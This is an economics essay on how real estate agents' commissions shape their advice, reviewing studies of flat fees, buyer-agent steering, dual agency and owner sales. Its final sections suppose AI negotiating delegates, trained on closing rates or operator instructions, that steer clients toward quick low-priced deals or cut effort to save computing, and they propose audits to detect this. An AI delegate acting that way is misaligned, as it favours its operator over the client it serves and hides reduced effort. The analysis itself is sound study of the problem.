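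In these studies, clients seem to lose little or nothing on price when the agent gets no share of it. But owners choose whether to hire a flat-fee agent, and those who do may be unusually good at selling houses. Arman Javaherian, whose company is building software to replace buyers' agents, told HousingWire that such people probably already know how to do much of the work. Their skill would raise the prices of flat-fee homes, while the missing services might lower them. The agent's job is also different, since an agent who only posts a listing doesn't advise the owner on offers. The studies are therefore better evidence about whether owners need full service than about how an agent's share of the price affects the advice.

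The Netherlands offers a better comparison. Traditional agents there charge the seller about 2 percent of the price after the sale. In 2005, other agents began charging €400 to €1,300 in advance, with no share of the price and no fee for completing the sale. They still advised on the asking price and negotiated with buyers, but the owner showed the house. Both kinds of agent advertised on the same public website.

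Gautier, Siegmann and van Vuuren (2017), in *Real-Estate Agent Commission Structure and Sales Performance*, compared different sales of the same house, using data on 380,252 sales of 162,061 houses. Flat-fee agents sold homes for 2.7 percent more than other agents did, and about 18 percent faster. At the average price, the owner gained more than €5,300 and also saved on the fee.

Flat-fee homes had asking prices about 2.6 percent higher, which accounts for nearly the whole price gap. Traditional agents earn nothing until a house sells, so they have a reason to recommend a low asking price, and the gap could reflect their slanted advice. But higher asking prices should also have slowed sales, and the flat-fee homes that sold did so faster. Their apparent speed is partly due to leaving out unsold homes, since homes with flat-fee agents were 5.7 percentage points less likely to sell. When Gautier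 and colleagues included the unsold homes, the difference in speed almost disappeared. Correcting for them lowered the price gap only from 3.0 to 2.9 percent.

Dutch owners also chose their agents, so the more sophisticated ones may have picked flat fees. If those owners had been the first to try flat fees, the price gap should have shrunk as flat fees spread, but it didn't. Gautier and colleagues also looked at 3,680 sales in which the owner started with a flat-fee agent and finished with a traditional one. If the sellers' own skill explained the gap, these owners should have got higher prices than other clients of traditional agents, but they got about the same. This test isn't conclusive, because owners may have switched after discovering that they were bad at showing a house. Owners who show their own homes may also sell them better than an agent would, whatever the fee.

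### Lower pay for the buyer's agent

The evidence that agents respond to pay is stronger for buyers' agents. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) covers 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. About 59 percent of sellers offered the buyer's agent 2.5 percent of the price, and 31 percent offered 2 percent. Buyers themselves couldn't see these rates.

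Homes that offered a commission below 2.5 percent were 5 percentage points less likely to sell, in a sample where 65 percent of listings sold. Those that sold took about eight days, or 12 percent, longer, with no detectable effect on the price. The chance of a sale also rose with the commission. Compared with homes that offered more than 2.5 percent, those that offered exactly 2.5 percent were 3 percentage points less likely to sell, and those that offered less were 8 points less likely.

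The seller and the seller's agent set the commission rate, so low rates might come from owners who don't mind waiting or from agents who provide poor service. But few sellers seem to have thought hard about the rate. In national surveys that Barwick and colleagues cite, 70 percent of sellers contacted only one agent, and 3 percent called the commission the most important factor in their choice. Brokerage offices mostly followed their own habits. The office, year, area and type of property correctly predicted whether a listing had a low rate 91 percent of the time.

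Barwick and colleagues checked both concerns. Among listings by the same owner at different rates, the low-rate ones were 7 percentage points less likely to sell. To account for the effort of the seller's agent, they grouped listings by the same agent in the same year that would earn the agent's firm nearly the same commission. For example, a $500,000 home at 2 percent and a $400,000 home at 2.5 percent both earn the firm $10,000. Within these groups, the low-rate listings were still 5 percentage points less likely to sell. This comparison assumes that the two sides split the commission evenly, as they did in about 90 percent of the 70 settlement statements the researchers collected.

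These results suggest that buyers' agents steer clients away from homes that offer lower commissions. On a $400,000 home, the buyer's side receives $10,000 at 2.5 percent and $8,000 at 2 percent. The median agent in a 2007 NAR survey kept 60 percent, so such an agent would lose $1,200 if the client bought a 2 percent home instead of a 2.5 percent home at the same price. An agent who keeps 1.5 percent of any increase in price would earn an extra $1,200 only if the client paid $80,000 more. The buyer's agent therefore has much more at stake in which house the client buys than in its price.

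Large firms may also have wanted to discourage commission-cutting. Offices with a bigger share of local listings handled fewer purchases of low-commission homes. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the six largest chains could account for about 40 percent of the fall in the chance of a sale.

Agents were still steering buyers in the early 2020s. ConsumerAffairs' *Study finds real estate agents steer buyers away from low-commission homes* describes University of Texas at Austin research on 265,000 listings in 30 markets from June 2021 to February 2022. Homes that offered buyers' agents the lowest commissions were 51 percent less likely to sell and took 33 percent longer to sell. The data predate the 2024 rule changes, which should weaken the incentive to steer. A buyer's agent whose written agreement guarantees 2.5 percent earns that rate whatever the seller offers, as long as the buyer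 is willing to cover any shortfall.

### Commissions that rise with the price

The most direct test of the marginal share would use a commission that rises steeply above a target price, such as the 22.5 percent of everything above $280,000 in the earlier example, but none of these studies examines one. Barwick and colleagues mention only one sliding scale for sellers, and its rate fell at higher prices. Boston agents in the 1920s typically charged 2.5 percent of the first $40,000 and 1 percent of the rest.

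Some firms let agents keep a larger share of the commission as they bring in more revenue. Nanda and colleagues quote a scale on which agents start at 70 percent, then keep 75 percent once they bring in $150,000, 80 percent at $250,000 and 90 percent at $500,000. With a 3 percent commission on the seller's side, the agent's share of each extra dollar in the sale price would rise from 2.1 cents to 2.7 cents. But the steps depend on the agent's total revenue, so an agent just short of the next step has an extra reason to close another sale, even at a poor price.

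Salespeople at a business-software company manipulated the closing dates of their deals because their commission rates rose as they sold more, according to a study by Larkin that Barwick and colleagues cite. A real estate agent near the next step on a brokerage's commission scale has a similar temptation.

Annual sales targets may have helped sellers in the Netherlands. In the last quarter of the year, the price advantage of flat-fee agents over traditional agents fell from about 3.1 percent to 1.4 percent. Gautier and colleagues suggest that traditional agents were working harder to meet their targets. If those agents had mainly been pressing clients to accept low offers, the gap should have grown.

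### One agent or firm on both sides

An agent who represents the seller and also finds the buyer can collect both halves of the commission. Suppose the agent's own buyer offers $290,000 for a house, and a buyer with another agent would pay $300,000. With the usual split, the agent would keep $8,700 from the first sale and $4,500 from the second. Selling to the first buyer earns the agent $4,200 more and costs the owner $9,400. An owner with both offers would take the higher one, but the agent might recommend the first offer before the second buyer has seen the house.

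Firms have a similar incentive when one of their agents represents the buyer and another represents the seller. Han and Hong (2015) report in *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry* that these in-house sales make up about 20 percent of home sales in North America. Many firms pay their agents a bonus for in-house sales. But some of these sales may happen simply because the buyer likes a house that the firm has listed, especially if the firm has many listings.

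To separate the two explanations, Han and Hong studied sales in a large metropolitan area from 2001 to 2009, when a new law began requiring agents to tell clients in writing if the same firm represented both sides. Buyers' agents who split each commission with their firm were more likely to make in-house sales than agents who kept the whole commission, especially when the seller offered them a low commission rate. Han and Hong expected this because firms that take part of each commission have more reason to pay the bonuses. The pattern became much weaker after the law took effect.

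Agents choose their firms, so a simple comparison could reflect differences between firms. But neither agents nor clients chose the date of the law, and a lasting difference between firms can't easily explain a change at that date. The law changed only what clients knew, not commissions, so the result supports the idea that agents profit from clients' ignorance of their incentives. Han and Hong estimate that buyers' own preferences explained 64 percent of in-house sales and agents' promotion explained the other 36 percent, which would be about 7 percent of all home sales. They calculate that the law made buyers in that market $690 million better off.

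Sellers can lose as well. Han and Hong cite a study by Gardiner, Heisler, Kallberg and Liu, which found that homes in Hawaii sold for less, and sooner, when one agency represented both sides. Both effects weakened after a 1984 law required full disclosure. We would expect lower prices and quicker sales if agents were eager to close with a particular buyer.

Zillow, which runs a large home-listing website, estimates that sellers lost $1.49 billion from 2023 to 2025 in sales where the same agent represented both sides (Real Estate News, *Sellers lose over $2K on typical dual agency transaction*, 2026). The estimated loss per home was about $2,165, or 0.7 percent of a $300,000 price.

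The loss per home is more credible than the total. Dividing the total by the loss per home gives about 690,000 sales. That is close to 4.7 percent of the 15 million sales Zillow reviewed, the share it counted as having one agent on both sides. But only 6.8 million of the 15 million sales met the criteria for the comparison, so Zillow seems to have applied the average loss to many sales that did not. Paul Carrillo, an economist at George Washington University, said that the findings fit economic theory but that the dollar totals require very strong assumptions (Garza, 2026, *Zillow Claims Off-Market Sellers Lost Over $1.3 Billion*).

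Even the smaller figure may partly reflect which houses and sellers end up in these deals. An owner in a hurry may accept a lower price from the agent's own buyer. Levitt and Syverson's Illinois data also showed practically no price difference for clients' homes when the buyer had no separate agent.

Zillow has a commercial interest in the dispute because homes that agents sell privately don't attract buyers to its website. The same report put sellers' losses from private sales outside the MLS at 1.3 percent of the price. Compass, a brokerage that promotes private marketing, claims its program raises prices by 2.9 percent. Garza notes that neither company is an objective source.

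Hayunga reached a different conclusion from Zillow's in a paper he submitted to a journal in March 2026. *A New Study Says Private Listings Sell for More* (Williams, 2026) reports that he used MLS records from 2002 to 2022 and data from the Texas Real Estate Commission. He counted a sale as private if the home had spent no days on the market because the agent entered it in the MLS only after the deal. These homes sold for 1.7 percent more than comparable ones, and the premium for luxury homes was 8 percent. The premium was the same whether one agent, one firm or two firms handled the sale.

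Hayunga concludes that agents' conflicts of interest don't explain private sales, but his method probably makes private sales look better than they are. If a private listing attracts no good offer, the owner can put it on the MLS, where it counts as an ordinary sale. The private group would therefore contain mostly successes. The premium for private sales also largely disappeared in the last two years of his data, after NAR adopted its Clear Cooperation policy, which requires agents to put publicly advertised homes on the MLS promptly.

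Zillow counted a sale as private only if the same agent or office represented both sides and the home went under contract or closed within a day of appearing as active. The 1.3 percent loss it found therefore combines the effects of limited advertising and the double commission. Hayunga's finding separates the two effects, but only among private sales, so it doesn't contradict Zillow's estimate for agents who represent both sides of a publicly advertised sale.

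### Share of the price or fee for closing

The completion fee has the clearer effect on what agents do. Buyers' agents favor homes that earn them a higher commission, and agents promote in-house sales when their firms reward them for it. In both cases, the agent's pay depends on which deal closes, and a few thousand dollars' difference in the price barely changes it. It is less certain that sellers lose money when one agent represents both sides, but in Hawaii these sales were faster and at lower prices, which suggests that they do.

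None of these studies changed the agent's share of the price while keeping the completion fee the same. Full-commission agents keep twice as much of each extra dollar, but they also get twice as much for closing, and the evidence on whether their clients get higher prices is mixed. A finding of no difference, even if correct, wouldn't refute the commission explanation for the own-home premium, because 3 cents of each extra dollar is still a weak reason to wait for a higher offer. The Dutch result suggests that removing both incentives needn't lower the price, at least when the owner does some of the work.

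An owner can address the double commission without solving the harder problem of the agent's share. The listing agreement can pay the seller's agent the same amount whoever brings the buyer, and the owner can ask the agent's firm not to pay a bonus for an in-house sale. The agent would still want to close soon but would have less reason to prefer one buyer to another.

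## What owners get when they sell without an agent

An owner who sells a house alone has an incentive to hold out for a good price and gets no slanted advice from an agent. But the owner knows less about the market than an agent does and may reach fewer buyers. Comparing these sales with sales through agents therefore measures the value of an agent's services minus the loss from the agent's conflict of interest. If an agent's advertising and advice would raise the price by 5 percent and the agent's haste lowers it by 3 percent, the client is 2 percent ahead before paying the commission.

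When an owner sells without hiring a seller's agent, the trade calls the sale "for sale by owner", or FSBO. About 91 percent of American sellers hire an agent, according to The Indian Express.

### Why the raw price gap misleads

The National Association of Realtors has long advertised a large difference in price. Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné (2007), in *The Relative Performance of Real Estate Marketing Platforms*, quote its claim, from a 2005 survey, that the median home sold through an agent brought $230,000 and the median FSBO home $198,200. The association added that the types of homes did not differ significantly. In its 2002 survey the FSBO median was 27 percent lower, as Bernheim and Meer (2008) note in *How Much Value Do Real Estate Brokers Add?*

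These figures compare different kinds of houses. In a hypothetical town, 50 small houses sell for $250,000 each and 50 large ones for $450,000 each, with or without an agent. If 20 owners of small houses and 5 owners of large ones sell without an agent, their average price is $290,000, while the owners who use agents average $370,000. The average with an agent is 28 percent higher, even though using an agent doesn't change the price of any house.

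FSBO sellers in the association's 2002 survey also tended to be older and less wealthy than other sellers. In early 2004, 44 percent of FSBO homes never reached the open market, because the buyer and seller already knew each other. A mother who sells to her son may deliberately charge him less than a stranger would pay.

The raw price gap between homes sold with and without an agent can go in either direction. On the Stanford University campus, homes with a seller's agent sold for 43 percent more than homes without one, adjusting only for the year of sale. In Madison, Wisconsin, homes listed on a for-sale-by-owner website sold for 11 percent more than homes sold through agents.

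### A website for owners in Madison

FSBOMadison.com, a for-sale-by-owner (FSBO) site, started in 1998 with ten listings. For most of the period that Hendel and colleagues studied, an owner paid $150 for a yard sign and six months on the site, and did the rest of the work. An owner who listed through an agent on the MLS usually paid a 6 percent commission. FSBO sellers sometimes agreed to pay a buyer's agent, typically 3 percent, which halved their saving.

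Hendel and colleagues combined the site's records with those of the MLS and the city assessor. This gave them 15,606 listings of single-family homes from 1998 to 2004, not counting new construction. They used the city's records to see whether each house had sold, and for how much, even if the owner had switched services.

| Where the owner first listed | Listings | Sold there | Sold after switching | Did not sell |
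|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS, through an agent | 12,468 | 86.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| FSBO website | 3,138 | 68.6% | 22.2% | 9.2% |

Homes sold through the website had prices 11 percent higher, mostly because the site grew while house prices were rising. Adjusting for the date of sale cuts the gap to about 4 percent, and also adjusting for the house and neighborhood cuts it to 3.2 percent. These are prices before commission, so the FSBO seller's saving on commission is additional.

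Homes that started on the website took 20 days longer to sell, on average, than MLS homes. Those that sold on the site took only about a day longer, while those whose owners gave up and hired an agent took 69 days longer. The one-day difference understates the delay from starting on the website, because it leaves out every owner who failed to sell there. Of all the homes that eventually sold, 53 percent sold within 90 days, but those that started on the website were about 12 percentage points less likely to do so.

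Owners selling without an agent were therefore less likely to sell on the first attempt. But those who started on the website were about 2 percentage points more likely to sell in the end, after adjustment, because they could still turn to an agent.

### Patience, skill and switching

A patient owner or a good bargainer might get a high price anywhere and also be more willing to try selling alone. Hendel and colleagues expected patient owners to start on the website. Everyone who shops there can also see the MLS, so an owner can try the cheap site first and later pay to reach the remaining buyers. An owner who fails to sell on the MLS has little reason to move to the website, because its shoppers have already passed on the house. Only 30 of the 12,468 homes first listed on the MLS sold on the website.

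To check whether the website attracted better houses, the study compared sales of the same house at different times. It covered 2,023 houses that sold more than once, 645 of them by different routes. A house still sold for about 2.5 percent more when it started on the website. Lasting advantages of the house, such as a view or a good street, can't explain that difference.

Differences between sellers are harder to control for. One method compares owners who sold on the website with owners who started there and then switched to an agent. Both groups chose to try selling alone, so they should be more alike than FSBO sellers and other owners are. Their prices differed by only 0.3 percent, well within the margin of error. If luck decided who had to switch, this suggests that hiring an agent did not affect the price. But switching may also depend on patience. A patient owner might stay on the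 site longer, or be more willing to start again with an agent.

In Madison, agents' own homes sold for about 2.1 percent more than clients' homes and took no longer to sell. FSBO homes sold for another 1.1 percent more than agents' own, a difference too small to be reliable. Hendel and colleagues reason that FSBO sellers are unlikely to be better at selling than professionals, so skill alone can't be offsetting a large price benefit from the MLS. The argument is weaker for patience, since people who choose a slow way to sell could be more patient than agents.

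They also found 265 sellers who had listed properties by both routes. The same seller got 1.65 percent more when starting on the website, but the margin of error runs from about 2 percent less to 5 percent more, so the FSBO premium may be zero. The range excludes the possibility that agents raised the price by enough to cover a 6 percent commission, or even half of it.

People who used the website for one sale also got about 0.9 percent more when they sold through an agent. That estimate is only borderline significant, but it suggests that part of the apparent benefit of selling alone comes from the kind of people who do it.

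The published version, Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magne (2009), still finds that prices before commission are no lower without an agent, but that sales are slower and less certain. It also finds that patient sellers use the website, while patient buyers more often buy through the MLS, where they avoid those sellers. Some of the delay would then come from the owners' willingness to wait. The working paper had suggested that the website was slower because it was smaller, but the published version reports no direct evidence for this.

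The data cover one university town, Madison, and end before the housing slump. The website was also unusually successful, with a quarter of new listings by 2004, so an owner with only a yard sign might do much worse. In Mims (2010), *The Superfluousness of Realtors*, Nevo says he expects such sites to coexist with the MLS because people want different things.

### Homes on the Stanford campus

Owners in Madison who sold without an agent also sold without the MLS, so the comparison mixes the value of the listing with the value of the agent. Bernheim and Meer studied a market where the two were separate, Stanford's campus housing. Stanford owns the land under roughly 800 homes and lets only faculty and some senior staff buy them. Its housing office lists homes for free, whether or not the seller has an agent, publishes recent prices and helps with the paperwork. Agents there still charge the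 usual percentage.

Bernheim and Meer found in their 2008 working paper that a seller's agent made no difference to the price. In the published article, *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services are Unbundled?* (2013), they concluded that an agent lowers it by 5.9 to 7.7 percent. The table compares the 2008 paper with a January 2012 revision that reports the same range as the article.

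| | 2008 working paper | 2012 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sales studied | 680, from 1980 to 2005 | 755, from 1980 to January 2008 |
| Sales with a seller's agent | 95 | 133 |
| Price with an agent, adjusting only for year | 32% higher | 43% higher |
| Also adjusting for recorded features and neighborhood | No difference | No difference |
| Comparing sales of the same home | No difference | 5.9% lower |
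| Same home, with separate price trends for different types of home | Not reported | 7.5% lower |
| Time to sell, same home | 42% shorter | 6% shorter (not significant) |

The top of the range, 7.7 percent, also adjusts for how long the seller had lived in the home.

Bernheim and Meer don't explain the change, but a comparison of the versions narrows it down. A new method can't be the main reason, because the estimate had already moved from zero to 5.9 percent in the same-home comparison that both versions use. The sales of 2007 and January 2008 can't be the main reason either, since Bernheim and Meer report that leaving them out changes the results only slightly. That leaves the sales of 2006 and corrections to the older records. They must have revised the records somehow, because the total number of campus sales fell from 1,122 to 1,064 even though the later version covers two more years.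 The lower estimate had appeared by March 2010, in the draft that Bernheim and Meer (2010) called *Do Sellers' Brokers Raise or Reduce Home Prices?*

The two results are also closer than they look, because their margins of error overlap. The 2008 estimate ranges from about 6 percent lower to 6 percent higher, and the later one from 12 percent lower to 1 percent higher. The same-home comparison depends on homes that sold at least twice, and the later version has only 189 of them. Neither version gives a seller much reason to expect an agent to earn back the commission. At a 5 percent commission, the agent would have to raise the price by 5.26 percent for the seller to break even.

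Sellers who hire agents might get lower prices because they are weaker bargainers, in which case they should also do badly as buyers. Bernheim and Meer tested this with 125 purchases by people who had also sold a campus home. The buyers who had used an agent for their own sale got about the same discounts from the asking price as the others. But there were only 17 of them, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

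Asking prices are more direct evidence of the agents' advice. When the same home sold with an agent, the initial asking price was about 6 percent lower, nearly the same as the drop in the final price. This resembles the Dutch finding that sellers with traditional agents asked for less than sellers with flat-fee agents. The results for time fit less well. Sellers took nearly ten months on average, so a 6 percent shorter wait with an agent saves only about two and a half weeks. That is little time to gain for giving up 6 percent of the price, and the saving may not be real.

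The Stanford estimate of clients' net loss is also larger than the premium of roughly 1.5 to 4 percent that agents get on their own homes, when it should be smaller. Agents have the same skills whether they sell their own home or a client's, so the premium should reflect nearly the full cost of the conflict of interest. Clients also get some benefit from the agent's work that owners selling alone do not, and this should offset part of that cost. Campus agents may have given unusually cautious advice about asking prices, or the true loss may be nearer the low end of the estimate's margin of error.

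Bernheim and Meer argue that Stanford is a fair test of what a seller's agent adds. Many faculty live off campus, and campus prices have followed those in the surrounding towns. Owners off campus could get much the same information about recent sales from local newspapers. But Stanford decides who may buy homes on campus, so an agent's skill at finding buyers is of little use there, and the result probably understates what agents are worth elsewhere. The result also doesn't show differences between agents. After adjustment for recorded features, one busy agent got prices about 9 percent higher than the rest.

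The housing office received an early version of the research in late 2006, and it circulated among homeowners, some of whom seem to have taken it seriously. The share of sellers who used an agent fell from 59.5 percent in 2006 to 28.6 percent in 2007.

### Studies that favor agents

Other studies find that owners lose money by selling alone. Miller, Sanchez and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Real Estate Commissions at Any Price*, examined two markets between January 2016 and July 2017. Homes sold by their owners went for significantly less than comparable homes sold with agents, and the difference was larger than a 6 percent commission. The gap remained after they tried to correct for the owners' choice to sell alone.

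An earlier study by two of the same researchers covered 1.3 million sales, more than 200,000 of them FSBO. They compared each price with a computer's estimate of the home's value and found that FSBO prices were about 5.5 percent lower, as Valuation Review reported. Sklarz and Miller (2017) acknowledge that their only control for quality was a home's age, which they used as a sign of its condition.

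Part of the disagreement may come from which sales count as FSBO. The Madison and Stanford studies cover homes that owners advertised to all the available buyers on a well-known service. A broader set of FSBO sales may include private deals between relatives and homes that owners advertised badly. The Madison data also come from a strong market, where buyers may have searched harder.

Older research is just as divided. Bernheim and Meer list two studies from the 1980s in which agents raised prices, and others that found no effect. Some of the early samples had fewer than 150 sales. They also cite Liao and Chang, who found that agents raised the prices of cheaper homes and lowered those of expensive ones. Stelk and Zumpano describe a rough consensus that agents don't necessarily change the price but tend to sell homes faster. The results from Madison and from the first version of the Stanford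 study fit this pattern.

### What the owner of a $400,000 house keeps

Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 through an agent, and the total commission is 5.5 percent, split evenly between the two sides. An owner who sells alone still pays the buyer's agent 2.75 percent. Bernheim and Meer put the price of an MLS entry, an appraisal and a lawyer at about $1,400 in the 2000s, so this example uses $2,500 for today. It also assumes the sale takes three weeks longer, as in Madison, with interest, taxes and upkeep of $400 a week.

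The table shows three possible prices for an owner who sells alone: the same price as with an agent, a price 5.5 percent lower, as Sklarz and Miller found, and a price 6.3 percent higher. The last assumes that an agent lowers the price by 5.9 percent, the smallest loss in the 2013 Stanford article.

| | With a seller's agent | Alone, same price | Alone, 5.5% less | Alone, 6.3% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
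| Sale price | $400,000 | $400,000 | $378,000 | $425,100 |
| Seller's agent | $11,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Buyer's agent | $11,000 | $11,000 | $10,400 | $11,700 |
| MLS entry, appraisal and lawyer | $0 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Three more weeks | $0 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Owner keeps | $378,000 | $385,300 | $363,900 | $409,700 |

At the same sale price, an owner who sells without an agent is $7,300 better off. That gain disappears if the home sells for about $7,500 less, or just under 2 percent, so a small mistake in pricing or bargaining can cost as much as the agent would have.

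The $7,300 also assumes that the owner manages to sell without an agent. In Madison, about a quarter of the homes that started on the website and eventually sold were sold through an agent. If an owner has the same one-in-four chance of having to pay the $11,000 after all, the average gain falls to about $4,600. An owner who spends 60 hours on advertising, showings and paperwork would then earn about $77 an hour.

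An owner could save up to another $11,000 by refusing to pay the buyer's agent. A seller with an agent can also refuse, and in either case the buyer may then offer less.

### Selling with a chatbot's advice

A chatbot can supply some of the knowledge an owner lacks. In March 2026, a technology journalist who had never sold a house before used one to sell his family's three-bedroom house in New York's Hudson Valley, as he recounted in The Indian Express. He paid a company called Homecoin $200 to put the house on the MLS, and over three weeks he asked the chatbot hundreds of questions about photographs, staging, forms and the wording of the listing. He had buyers' agents write to him instead of calling, pasted their messages into the chatbot and sent back its replies, and one of the agents was sure he was a professional.

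The chatbot made one serious mistake. When he complained about having to pay the buyer's agent, it told him to state in the listing that he was offering 0 percent. Rules adopted after the 2024 settlement forbid this, and he could have been fined. He recognized the mistake only because Homecoin had warned him that it was common.

Nearly 20 parties booked viewings for the first weekend, and the seller began to worry that he had set the price too low. The chatbot replied that a low price could attract several offers. By Monday evening he had three, all well above the asking price. The chatbot recommended the most certain offer, which was slightly below the highest, and he and his wife agreed. He then asked the buyers to pay their own agent's 2 percent commission, which saved him more than $12,000. The house sold for $605,000, and a lawyer handled the closing.

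He estimates that using AI made him more than $90,000. About $36,000 of this is the commission he would have paid to both sides at the old 6 percent rate. The rest is the difference between the sale price and his asking price, which shows only that he asked for less than buyers would pay. A seller's agent charging 2.75 percent would have cost about $16,600, which is a more reasonable estimate of his saving before the lawyer's fee and his own time. An agent might also have suggested a higher asking price, although the ones he interviewed mostly agreed with his guess of $550,000.

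His account is an anecdote about a desirable house in a strong market, and he writes about AI for a living. Sellers who get no offers are less likely to publish their experiences.

The chatbot advised taking a slightly lower but safer offer. A seller might distrust that advice from an agent, who is paid only if the sale closes. The chatbot earned nothing from the sale, so a financial interest in closing can't explain its recommendation. It also would have lost nothing by being wrong about the buyer's agent's fee, while the owner would have paid the fine.

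## How a fee per completed deal would shape an AI delegate

An AI delegate is a system that negotiates or buys things for a person or firm. Unlike the chatbot that advised the Hudson Valley seller, it could work for a completion fee, which would go to the company that runs it. The model gains nothing when a house sells for $310,000 instead of $300,000. A human agent's commission can affect the advice directly because the agent receives it, but a delegate's fee affects its advice only if the fee influences how the company builds or adjusts the software, whether or not anyone there intends this.

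Promising the model a reward seems to do little. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested two models on 60 personal-assistant tasks, in 240 runs. Prompts that described incentives had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. A policy that changed the computing resources behind each task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60 to 100 percent, at 4.8 times the cost. The tasks weren't negotiations, and 240 runs could be too few to detect a modest effect. Still, the company decides how much computing to pay for, and its fee gives it a reason to care about that cost.

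### From the company's fee to the client's advice

The company could train the model on its own past negotiations and count each closed deal as a success. Suppose asking for $310,000 instead of taking $300,000 works nine times in ten, and the tenth owner leaves and sells for $295,000 through someone else. Owners who ask for more get $308,500 on average, but the company closes only 90 percent of their deals. Training on closings would teach the model to recommend taking $300,000. The company might choose this measure simply because it records every closing and can't observe what a more patient owner would have got.

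Written instructions are quicker to change. An operator might tell the model to help the client reach an agreement, which sounds harmless, or to stress the risk of losing the buyer. Clients rarely see these instructions, but an auditor with access could read them in minutes.

Companies also test two versions of a product on different customers and keep the one with the better figures, so the choice of figures matters a lot. They might resemble the ones that Ridley, a Colorado company that sells AI tools to homeowners for a flat fee, advertised in a press release from its first months: 57 sales, an average of 33 days on the market, and sale prices at 98.3 percent of the asking price. A low asking price improves all three. A house listed at $310,000 that sells for $300,000 after two months scores 96.8 percent. If the owner lists it at $290,000 and sells within a week for $288,000, it scores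 99.3 percent, but the owner gets $12,000 less. Nothing in the release suggests that Ridley tunes its software to these figures, but a company that did would push owners toward quick, low-priced sales without anyone ordering it.

The company can also use the same figures to choose a model. If a new version closes 2 percent more deals, a manager may adopt it without asking whether it bargains less hard. A cheaper model is also tempting when the fee is the same whichever model the company uses.

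### When another round is worth the risk

Suppose a buyer offers *P* for a client's house, and the delegate could refuse and ask for *D* more. The buyer agrees to pay the extra with probability *q* and otherwise leaves. If the deal closes, the company earns a fixed fee *F* plus a share *m* of the price. If the buyer leaves, the company still expects to earn *W* from this client, perhaps from a later buyer. Another round of negotiation costs the company *c*.

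Accepting the offer brings the company F + mP. Refusing it brings F + m(P + D) with probability *q*, and *W* otherwise, less the cost of the round. A delegate that maximizes the company's income therefore refuses only if

qmD > (1 − q)(F + mP − W) + c.

The left side is the expected increase in the fee. The right side is the expected loss if the buyer leaves, plus the cost of bargaining.

With a fixed fee, *m* is zero, so the left side is zero too. As long as the company would lose something if the deal failed (*W* is below *F*), no improvement in the price justifies any risk of losing the deal. The delegate would take $300,000 even if it had a 99 percent chance of getting $330,000.

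A share of the price gives the delegate less reason to hold out for a better offer than one might expect. If *m* is 1.5 percent, *P* is $300,000, *q* is 98 percent, and *F*, *W* and *c* are zero, the delegate needs a price at least $6,122 higher to justify a 2 percent risk of losing the buyer, even though its labor is free. Raising the share wouldn't change this amount, because *m* cancels out when the other terms are zero. A company with 10 percent of the price would gain more from a better offer but would also lose more if the buyer left.

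The owner is much less afraid of losing this buyer, because the owner would still have a house to sell. The figures in the table are based on the same $300,000 offer and 2 percent risk, with the added assumption that if the buyer leaves, the house later sells for $290,000 and the owner spends $1,000 while waiting.

| Who decides, and on what terms | Loss if the buyer leaves | Smallest increase worth the risk |
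|---|---|---|
| Human agent with 1.5%, who loses the client and spends $200 on the round | $4,500 | $19,700 |
| AI delegate with 1.5%, whose company loses the client | $4,500 | $6,122 |
| AI delegate with a fixed fee of $4,500, whose company loses the client | $4,500 | No amount is enough |
| AI delegate with 22.5% of the price above $280,000, whose company loses the client | $4,500 | $408 |
| AI delegate with 1.5%, whose company keeps the client | $150 | $204 |
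| Owner, who keeps 94% | $10,400 | $226 |

Because an AI delegate's labor is free, it has only about a third of the human agent's reluctance to take the risk. Most of the rest disappears if the company expects to keep the client after a failed deal, because a $10,000 drop in price then reduces its fee by only 1.5 percent of that amount, or $150. An ordinary percentage fee would then make the delegate about as willing as the owner to take the risk.

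A delegate whose labor is free can also be too patient. If refusing an offer costs the company nothing and carries no risk, any possible gain justifies waiting. In the stopping problem that compared agents' own homes with clients' homes, such a delegate would hold out for $320,000, the highest possible offer, while the owner paid $300 a week for the house. The owner would want to accept anything above about $314,900, which takes eight weeks on average. A delegate that cost $1 a week to run would wait for $317,700 and take 17 weeks. Its extra patience would cost the owner about $1,500, compared with about $11,000 for a human agent's haste.

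A company that counts the delay in its own income would be less extreme. At 10 percent interest, receiving a $4,500 commission one week later costs it about $9. With that weekly cost, its reservation price would be about $313,100, close to what the owner wants. A percentage commission could therefore suit software fairly well, even though it suits a human agent's costs badly.

This works only for sellers. A percentage fee rewards a buyer's delegate, like a human buyer's agent, for a higher price. If the delegate bargains the price down by *D*, the left side of the rule becomes negative, so even a round of bargaining that cost nothing and carried no risk would lower the company's income.

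### Which conditions of the housing case carry over

A company whose software has handled thousands of negotiations might have a larger information advantage than a human agent. It might even know how much a particular buyer raised earlier bids made through the same service. But a client can ask a different company's chatbot for a second opinion at almost no cost. In Illinois, the premium agents got on their own homes was about half as large on blocks where neighbors' sales made prices easy to judge. Second opinions might have a similar effect where the relevant facts are public.

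A firm that buys supplies through an AI delegate every week is in a stronger position than a one-time home seller, because it can split its orders between two services and compare prices. But regular use isn't enough if the client can't judge the result. Someone who buys shoes through an assistant every few months sees the price they paid, but may never learn that another shop had the same pair for less. Su derives a related result for long-lasting AI assistants: sustaining high effort requires less weight on future rewards when outcomes are easier to verify.

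Low effort is harder to notice in an AI delegate than in a real estate agent. An owner can see that an agent has held only one open house, but the client of an AI delegate receives a fluent message whether the company used its best model for ten minutes or a cheap one for a second. The fee is the same either way, so the company keeps whatever it saves on computing. This matters most in hard negotiations, if Su's results for hard tasks apply to them.

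Scarce time should matter much less for an AI delegate. A human agent who spends another week on one client has less time for the next, while software can handle both at once. Today's services still have limited time because people do much of the negotiating. As long as a licensed employee has to approve each counter-offer, another round takes expensive staff time and *c* stays well above zero.

### Records, tests and scale

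An auditor could give the same AI delegate the same offer a thousand times, change only the fee or the company's instructions, and count how often it recommends accepting. If the company has trained the model on closings, the auditor could also compare versions from before and after the training. These tests come close to the ideal experiment for housing researchers, who can't run it because they can't repeat a house sale with the same agent on a different commission.

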